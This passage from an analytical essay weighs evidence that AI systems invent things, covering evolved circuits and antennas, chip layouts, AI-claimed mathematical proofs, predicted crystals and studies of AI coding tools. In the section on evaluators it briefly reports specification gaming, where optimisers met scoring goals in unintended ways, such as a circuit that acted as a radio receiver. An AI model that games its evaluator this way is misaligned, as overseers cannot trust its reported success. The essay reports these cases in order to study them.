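fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (total output for the low tone) − k₂ × (total output for the high tone)|

The more a circuit's output differed between the two tones, the higher it scored. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, slight differences in measurement rewarded such circuits and the search got stuck on them. An earlier evaluator, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed because it did not reward the very small improvements that evolution depended on. Writing the evaluator took a good deal of skill, though Thompson did not have to know how the circuit would work.

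In the first generation, the best circuit gave a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input. The output was nearly right by generation 2,800, and the last visible faults disappeared by about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, mainly because it involved about 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

The final circuit needed only 32 cells. They interacted as analogue components with continuously varying voltages, rather than as ordinary digital logic, in which a signal is either on or off. Some cells had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not how it measured time. Neither a digital simulation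 of the circuit nor a copy made from separate components worked.

Thompson's circuit is one of the best examples of a machine producing a design that was new in kind. In Boden's terms, the search dropped the rule that logic cells are used for logic, which human designers follow because it makes circuits understandable. But other engineers could learn only a limited amount from the circuit. It gave them one working device with an unexplained part, and it didn't change what they could design next the way the integrated circuit did.

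The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during evolution, but its output flickered when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. A second chip of the same type also gave worse results. Another circuit from the final generation scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. The design was still impractical, because a manufacturer would not want to evolve every unit separately when a cheap clock would solve the problem on all of them.

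Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. Circuits that depended on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly. He expected this to take no longer than testing on one chip, because the chips could run in parallel, but he was not certain that it would work.

### An evolved antenna in space

NASA used a similar kind of search to design antennas for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes the two evolutionary programs the team used. One evolved instructions for constructing an antenna, and the other evolved a list of numbers that described its shape. The team built and tested the best antenna from each program. Hornby and colleagues report that both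 performed better than the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

NASA then changed the satellites' planned orbit, so the antennas had to meet new requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* explains that the programs needed only minimal changes. Tech Briefs says most of the changes were to the fitness functions. SpaceNews reports that the first design had taken about 10 hours of computing and the redesign took less than a month. The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006.

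Thompson's circuit depended on physical effects that nobody had characterised, but the behaviour of a bent wire follows from well-known equations, so a simulator could predict it accurately enough to guide the search. Engineers had also narrowed the search by choosing the basic form, a single wire. They tested the real antennas before launch, so they would probably have found any serious error in the simulator.

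The antenna had a strange, crooked shape that an engineer would probably not have drawn. It is better described as an improvement than as a new kind of device, because engineers had been using wire antennas for about a century. It was practical for this mission, because NASA preferred it to the contractor's design and could revise it quickly. One short mission isn't evidence that engineers in general came to prefer evolved antennas.

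### Radio chips, chip layouts and rocket engines

In December 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published a method for designing the tiny metal structures that guide signals in high-frequency radio chips. Engineers usually start with standard shapes and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton program divides the available area into small squares and selects which to fill with metal. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. Fully simulating each pattern would be too slow for a large search, so the team trained a neural network to predict the simulator's results almost instantly.

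The program produces irregular patterns in minutes, and the team had some of them made into working circuits. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand these patterns and that engineers still have to catch faulty designs. The program found useful designs outside the usual set of shapes, but the components do familiar jobs, such as matching one part of an amplifier to another.

The best-known use of AI in chip design is more disputed. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method, later named AlphaChip, for arranging the large blocks on a chip. A neural network learns to do this by reinforcement learning. It places the blocks one at a time and receives a reward at the end:

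reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Here λ and γ set the penalties for crowding too many wires or components into one area. The Google team claimed that the network took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did better, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. They also found that the reward was a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. Igor Markov, who works for the chip-design software company Synopsys, later criticised Google's original comparisons. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained the network on earlier chips, which the method relies on, and had used much less computing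 power. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it and let it stand with an addendum.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Google trained the network on confidential designs. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips, and that the chip company MediaTek has adopted it. This is good evidence that the layouts work, because a faulty one would be very expensive. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip is better than the best rival software, which is what the critics dispute. The case is relevant to premise 3, since these chips run AI systems. But the effect is probably modest, since Google itself reports that AlphaChip's layouts in a 2024 chip used wires only about 6 per cent shorter than its engineers' layouts did.

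Software can design rocket engines without using machine learning in the central step. In June 2024 LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, test-fired a small engine designed by its software, Noyron. According to the company, the 3D-printed copper engine worked on the first attempt and went from final specification to manufacturing in less than two weeks. In December the company fired an aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle.

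Engineers at LEAP 71 wrote physical formulas and manufacturing rules into Noyron, which uses them to calculate the shape of an engine. Rocket designers had also been studying aerospikes for more than half a century. The creative insight therefore came mostly from people, while the software made producing a detailed design much faster. A test of a few seconds is strong evidence that an engine is feasible, but a practical engine must also survive repeated full-length firings and be light and cheap enough for customers to choose it.

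The table compares the designs. The last column covers use beyond research and testing.

| Design | Who posed the problem | Who wrote the evaluator | New in kind, or only better | Built | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's bicycle frames | The researchers | The researchers | Better | No | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Thompson | Thompson, using a real chip | New in kind | Yes | No |
| ST5 antenna | NASA | NASA's team | Better, with an unusual shape | Yes | Yes, for one mission |
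| Princeton radio circuits | The researchers | The researchers, who trained a network to imitate a simulator | New shapes for familiar jobs | Yes | Research prototypes |
| AlphaChip layouts | Google | Google | Better, though critics dispute it | Yes | Yes, according to Google |
| LEAP 71 engines | The company | Its engineers, followed by test firings | Familiar kinds, designed faster | Yes | Ground tests in 2024 |

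People posed the problem and supplied the evaluator in every case, including the one that produced a new kind of design. These designs are not a random sample, but none of them supports a version of premise 1 in which the machine also decides what is worth designing.

### What an evaluator leaves out

Searching through many designs tends to magnify an evaluator's errors. A design's score can be written as:

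score = true quality + error

The design with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to include a favourable error. Suppose true quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best score among 1,000 designs is then about 4.6 above the mean, but true quality accounts for only 2.3 of that. Among a million designs, the best score is about 6.9 above the mean, and true quality accounts for 3.4. The larger search therefore finds a better design, but one that falls further short of its score when somebody builds it.

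The calculation assumes that errors are equally large for all designs. But engineers check simulators against the kinds of designs they already build, so errors are likely to be larger for unusual ones. This is a particular problem for creative insight, because a simulator may be least reliable when a program proposes a new kind of design.

Some errors come from how the goal is scored rather than from the physics. In Besiege, a machine rewarded for moving a boulder a long way can roll or carry it instead of throwing it, so Zhang and colleagues had to add penalties to rule this out. Similarly, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that met the scoring criteria by acting as a radio receiver.

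Testing real objects removes errors in the simulator but not errors in the goal. Thompson's evaluator got the physics exactly right because it used a real chip, but it did not test circuits on other chips or at other temperatures. Nothing in the search penalized a circuit for depending on that particular chip or temperature, so the result was suited to one corner of one chip in one laboratory.

People can repair an omission in an evaluator once they know about it. The MIT team added rules against impossible frames, and Thompson planned to add more chips. A capable AI system might help by listing unnoticed omissions, such as whether a worker could reach a bolt with a spanner, but someone would still have to measure how much each one matters. Some practical limits, such as what fuel will cost in ten years, are hard to put into any evaluator.

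More accurate evaluators also tend to be slower. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a language-model agent that improves the shape of a stent, a mesh tube that doctors expand inside an artery. A simulation of the stent expanding and springing back takes about two hours. At that speed, the 250,000 tests in Thompson's experiment would take one computer about 57 years.

The agent therefore has to choose its candidates much more carefully than evolution does. It reads the results as text, organised by the design's named features, and proposes up to three new designs in each round. This tests engineering judgement better than a blind search does, because the agent cannot make up for poor guesses by making huge numbers of them. However, it can only set values in a fixed description of the stent's shape, which has more than a thousand adjustable dimensions, so it might find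 an excellent stent but could not propose a treatment that doesn't need one.

With a faster approximation, engineers can evaluate more candidate designs, but the results contain more error. The Princeton team's neural network imitates a simulator that is itself an approximation, and Kahng's group raised a similar concern about AlphaChip's reward. Engineers usually search with the fast evaluator, check the best results with a slower one, and build only a few designs. This saves a lot of work, though a new chip may still take months to manufacture before anyone can measure it.

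The gap is much smaller for software, because running a program tests the program itself. This helps explain why systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for evolving code, work on problems whose solutions a computer can score. The smaller gap also supports the narrow version of premise 2. AI research still has a similar gap, since a change that improves a small model in a quick test may not improve a large one.

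## Discoveries credited to AI in mathematics and natural science

In mathematics, testing an AI differs little from giving it real work. A computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Mathematical results therefore test premise 1, that AI can originate inventive ideas, with little interference from practical limits. In chemistry and biology, results have to be checked by experiment, which takes longer and leaves more room for argument.

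### Sixty-eight problems of Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that are still unsolved. Some of the first open problems that AI systems solved were his, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). But companies that announce such successes don't have to reveal how many problems their systems failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this difficulty by giving five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem.

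The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that tracks Erdős problems, chose the 68 conjectures from the 652 that were still open. According to Epoch AI, he picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included a problem only if a person who solved it could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. The budget for each of the five systems was at most $20,400, so Astra's solutions cost no more than $10,200 each, including the cost of its failed attempts. That is a low score, but Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The score may also understate Astra's ability, because a correct argument counted only if the system could write it in Lean.

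This is modest but unusually clean evidence for premise 1. Specialists would probably have solved these two problems already if a routine method worked, although some problems remain open because they have attracted little attention. Erdős and Bloom supplied the problems and Lean checked the answers, but the model produced the arguments, building on mathematics that people had published.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

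A week later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a much bigger result from a more capable model that the company had not released. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for either a proof that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, or an example of a flow that breaks down under a smooth force. OpenAI's system produced an example of a breakdown, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex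 that shrinks and speeds up without limit.

The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force f stays smooth. Any chosen flow satisfies the equation automatically if f is defined as whatever is left after working out the other terms. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, f usually does too, which means pushing the fluid infinitely hard. For f to stay smooth, the other terms must cancel precisely even as they grow without limit.

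Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the strategy for doing this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they build a flow from an infinite sequence of layers that each behave well alone but break down in combination. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but the combined force was not smooth. Most people in the field were using computer simulations instead. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

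OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, the staff moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. People still made many of the research judgments, such as which problem looked most promising.

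The source of the last step is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related problems with help from several companies' models. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after it had heard of the pair's work. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the sessions helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that Bubeck accepted that the final proof used a method similar to the pair's.

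Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's training records. The answer matters a great deal for who deserves credit, but less for premise 1, because Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI to generate their proofs. On either account, people supplied the layered strategy and AI systems did a large part of the work that made it succeed.

### What Lean has checked

Lean accepted a proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem that differs slightly from the one in OpenAI's paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a small example to show how a proof can change when it is translated into Lean. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote an incorrect proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into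 Lean, it wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval therefore showed that the statement was true, but not that the original proof was correct.

The Navier–Stokes paper has similar mismatches. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore a bigger problem for readers who want to learn from the paper than for those who only want to know whether the theorem is true.

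On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of results. They include claims about famous questions, such as a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard for computers to solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each group of results answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

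About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 withdrawn or revised papers are only 2 per cent of the release, but experts will need a long time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would make the release more like Adamczewski and Bloom's test.

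Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A correct proof that specialists can't follow still settles a question, but it gives them few ideas for other problems.

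### Abel, Galois and the work in between

Klainerman notes that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof about fifth-degree equations, while Galois's theory, which explained the result, became fundamental throughout mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof resembles Abel's because it settles a question that others had already formulated. Klainerman doubts that it teaches much about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are unphysical and probably unstable. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but a few exceptional starting conditions, but neither people nor AI can yet prove that they do.

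Another OpenAI result, on Yang–Mills theory, also depended on earlier human work. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had proved it mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. The 1,147-page written version remains unpublished, and the committee members do not claim to understand it fully.

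The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof required more expert labour but no new idea. The other half of the prize problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Nobody has done similar groundwork for that, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

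But finishing someone else's programme can require creative insight. Klainerman's essay also describes the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton introduced the main tool, Ricci flow, and Grigori Perelman later made the breakthroughs that completed the proof. Perelman worked within Hamilton's programme, but his work was not a routine application of known methods. The AI proofs may contain similar insights, and specialists will have to read them closely to find out.

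Tsimerman expects AI to go beyond such proofs and propose good conjectures and definitions. In the same lecture, in July 2026, he predicted that it would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians, but that doesn't make it false. His stronger argument is that famous problems come with their concepts already developed. This is true of Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, but it concerns what AI has done so far, and later systems may do more.

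Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model itself had posed some of the problems in the manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these problems, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, and it has not published the prompts, which could show whether the mathematicians are right. Even if they are, posing a good question is much harder than posing just any question. For Tsimerman's forecast to come true, AI would have to pose conjectures that other mathematicians choose to work on, and the seven weeks between the release and late November were too short to see that.

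Researchers could also measure part of what makes a definition good. A program could add a new definition to Lean's large library of proofs and calculate how much shorter the proofs become. This version of Schmidhuber's compression measure would reward definitions that simplify known mathematics, but it might miss one like Galois's, which was most valuable for problems that nobody had yet posed.

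### From a theorem to a technology

In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a standard kind of logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some choice of their values. The fastest known methods take roughly 1.3ⁿ steps in the worst case, and the hypothesis holds that exponential growth is unavoidable. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will lead the effort to check the claim, and that a disproof would not automatically give faster methods for practical tasks.

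Suppose, for example, a new method takes 10³⁰ × 1.01ⁿ steps. It would be faster than the old one only for formulas with more than about 274 variables. At that size both methods need over 10³¹ steps, which would take a computer that does a billion billion steps a second hundreds of thousands of years. The new method would be a major theoretical discovery, but nobody would use it. So even for pure software, practical limits can prevent a theorem about speed from leading to a program that people prefer.

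### A disputed enzyme

An experiment can confirm a discovery about nature without showing who had the idea. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

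Both accounts could be true, since a model can help with a discovery even if people have given it most of the evidence. How much credit the model deserves for insight depends on what the findings contained. It would deserve almost none if the group had already worked out what the enzymes do and the model repeated this, but a good deal if the group had only puzzling data and the model proposed an explanation that nobody there had considered. Dated records of everything the group entered and everything the model produced would largely show which happened.

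This dispute and Buckmaster's both arose because researchers put unpublished work into a company's system and the company later announced a result on the same subject. As more scientists use these systems daily, it will get harder to find discoveries in which the AI's contribution is clearly separate from the researchers' own. Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed set of problems avoids much of this difficulty, but no one can compile a similar list of undiscovered enzymes.

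### Predicted crystals

The best-known claims in chemistry concern new materials. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for stable crystals. It works as follows:

1. Programs generate candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals.
2. A neural network predicts the energy of each candidate.
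3. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checks the promising ones.
4. The results become training data for the network, and the cycle repeats.

A compound counts as stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds:

stability margin = energy of the best rival mixture − energy of the compound

GNoME's count of new structures fell from 2.2 million to about 381,000 once the new structures were compared with one another, because finding one compound can mean that another no longer counts as stable. Suppose a compound has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom and the best alternative mixture has −1.95. The compound counts as stable because its energy is 0.05 lower. If someone then finds another compound that brings the mixture's energy down to −2.03, the first compound's energy is 0.03 higher and it no longer counts as stable.

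The share of the network's candidates that passed the quantum calculation rose from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent during the project. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is evidence that the predictions are often right. But Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. They argued that the word "material" should be reserved for compounds with some demonstrated use.

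*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders and software identifies the products from X-ray patterns. The software bases its first recipes on published ones and changes them when they fail. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

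In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They found errors in the automatic analysis and a more general problem with the predictions, which place each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a furnace, two similar elements often share positions at random, and the product is then frequently a compound that chemists already know.

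Heat favours this disorder. Free energy determines what forms at a given temperature, and if two elements share a set of positions equally, the disorder lowers it by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin that is about 0.06 electronvolts, enough to cancel a small stability margin. GNoME's calculations left out this effect because they ignored temperature. The A-Lab's experiments were real, but the software that evaluated their results was flawed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the results but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

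The table separates the contributions in each case.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Where the decisive idea came from | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Erdős problems | Erdős and Bloom | GPT-6 Astra, building on published mathematics | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes | The Clay Institute, then OpenAI's staff | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the strategy; the source of the last step is in dispute | Lean for the theorem, though not for the written proof |
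| Yang–Mills existence | The Clay Institute, then OpenAI | Balaban for the techniques, AI for completing them | Lean and five physicists |
| The 722 manuscripts | Mostly people, perhaps the model in some cases | Varies, and specialists are still reading | Lean for about 42 per cent of main results |
| Enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its own account | In dispute | Experiments can confirm the enzymes but not the credit |
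| GNoME | Google DeepMind | People for the search method, the network for choosing candidates | Quantum calculations, and 736 compounds from other laboratories |
| A-Lab | The Berkeley team | People for the system, software for the recipes | X-ray analysis, which outside chemists rejected |

### From a stable compound to a useful material

A manufacturer learns very little from even a correct prediction of stability, because it does not include a recipe, and finding one takes laboratory time. At 58 targets every 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to try all 381,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable. A hundred A-Labs could do it in three years, but only if their software could reliably identify what they had made.

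The compound also has to be useful. Merchant and colleagues listed 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions, which could make them suitable for batteries. A battery material must also survive thousands of charges without reacting with the parts next to it, and contain elements that are cheap and safe enough to use in large quantities. Stability isn't strictly necessary. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it changes too slowly for this to matter in practice.

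Learning to manufacture a material can take longer than discovering it. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. But the ceramic is brittle, and current flows poorly between its grains unless they line up. Manufacturers needed about two decades to produce long, flexible tapes of it, and the tapes are still too expensive for most ordinary wiring. If an AI system had predicted the ceramic in 1980, the discovery would have come seven years earlier, but manufacturers would still have had to do most of the work of developing the tapes.

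## From AI output to products in use: evidence from firms, patents and drug trials

Manufacturers needed two decades to turn a superconducting ceramic into tape. Software needs no factory and costs almost nothing to copy, so if AI is already putting more technology into use, the effect should appear there first.

### Code written and software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. Developers often adopt new tools when they are busy, and many apparent non-users use AI privately. The study therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the next 30 weeks.

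The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and return finished changes. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of releases (versions packaged for users) by 30 per cent.

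The last figure excludes autonomous agents because they cannot issue releases. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, so the gap is slightly smaller than it first appears. The table gives the percentage rise at each stage after developers adopted each of the first two kinds of tool. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
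|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 |
| Projects | 14 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 |

AI tends to write long-winded code, which inflates the first row, but that can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. The release figures are the least certain, because few developers issue releases regularly. Releases rose 29 per cent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code and almost not at all among users of OpenAI's Codex.

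Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a version of the weakest-link argument that Frey makes about invention. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. Suppose output at one stage is multiplied by A and people put the same effort as before into the next. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

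(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A 228 per cent rise in code makes A equal to 3.28, and the formula gives 54 per cent more files, close to the 51 per cent in the table. Applying it four more times gives 9 per cent more releases. An unlimited supply of code would also give about 9 per cent, because almost all the remaining delay is in the human work. Interactive agents raised releases by more than this maximum, presumably because they also help with the later stages. The model is very simplified, but it suggests a tool that writes even more code will do little for users unless it can also review and finish the code.

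Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser kept falling, as they had before the agents were released.

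During 2025 the share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the extra apps serve small groups of users especially well. That conclusion seems too quick, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches 10 ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps reach 10 ratings. But the flat totals mean that any new successes were small or took users from other new apps.

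The apps may be worse on average, or people may have no more time than before to find and try new ones. The data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might help most.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed, within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

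The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth might have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer with co-workers whose use of AI had not changed in the same month, and their preferred estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times as many pull requests. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI and continued to rise with further use. Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

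He and colleagues call the result an upper bound because conditions were unusually good: the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had a lot of recent code. After adoption, output rose by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Most firms with older code and tighter budgets would probably gain less. Later tools could still exceed the bound. Average spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months.

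The extra code then needed review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded by having AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to reverse more of their changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but a count of reversals would miss many faults, and nobody measured whether customers got a better product.

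### How AI-designed drugs have fared

Drug developers have to show that a product works before they can sell it. In phase 1 of a clinical trial, they give the drug to a small group, often of healthy people, to check its safety and find a dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it helps patients, and in phase 3 they test it on a much larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment.

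Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined the record of companies built around AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that these companies had put 75 molecules into trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed phase 1 and 21 of those had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That is a success rate of 88 per cent, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, only about 40 per cent succeeded.

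*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether the body absorbs and tolerates it. Phase 2 tests the biological hypothesis that acting on a particular target in the body will relieve the disease. On this account, AI has become good at designing molecules but is no better than people at choosing what the molecules should do.

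The phase 2 success rate is too uncertain to show how drugs developed with AI compare with the industry average. It comes from only 10 trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Estimates of the industry average also differ, with BioSpace giving 29 per cent and other sources treating 40 per cent as normal.

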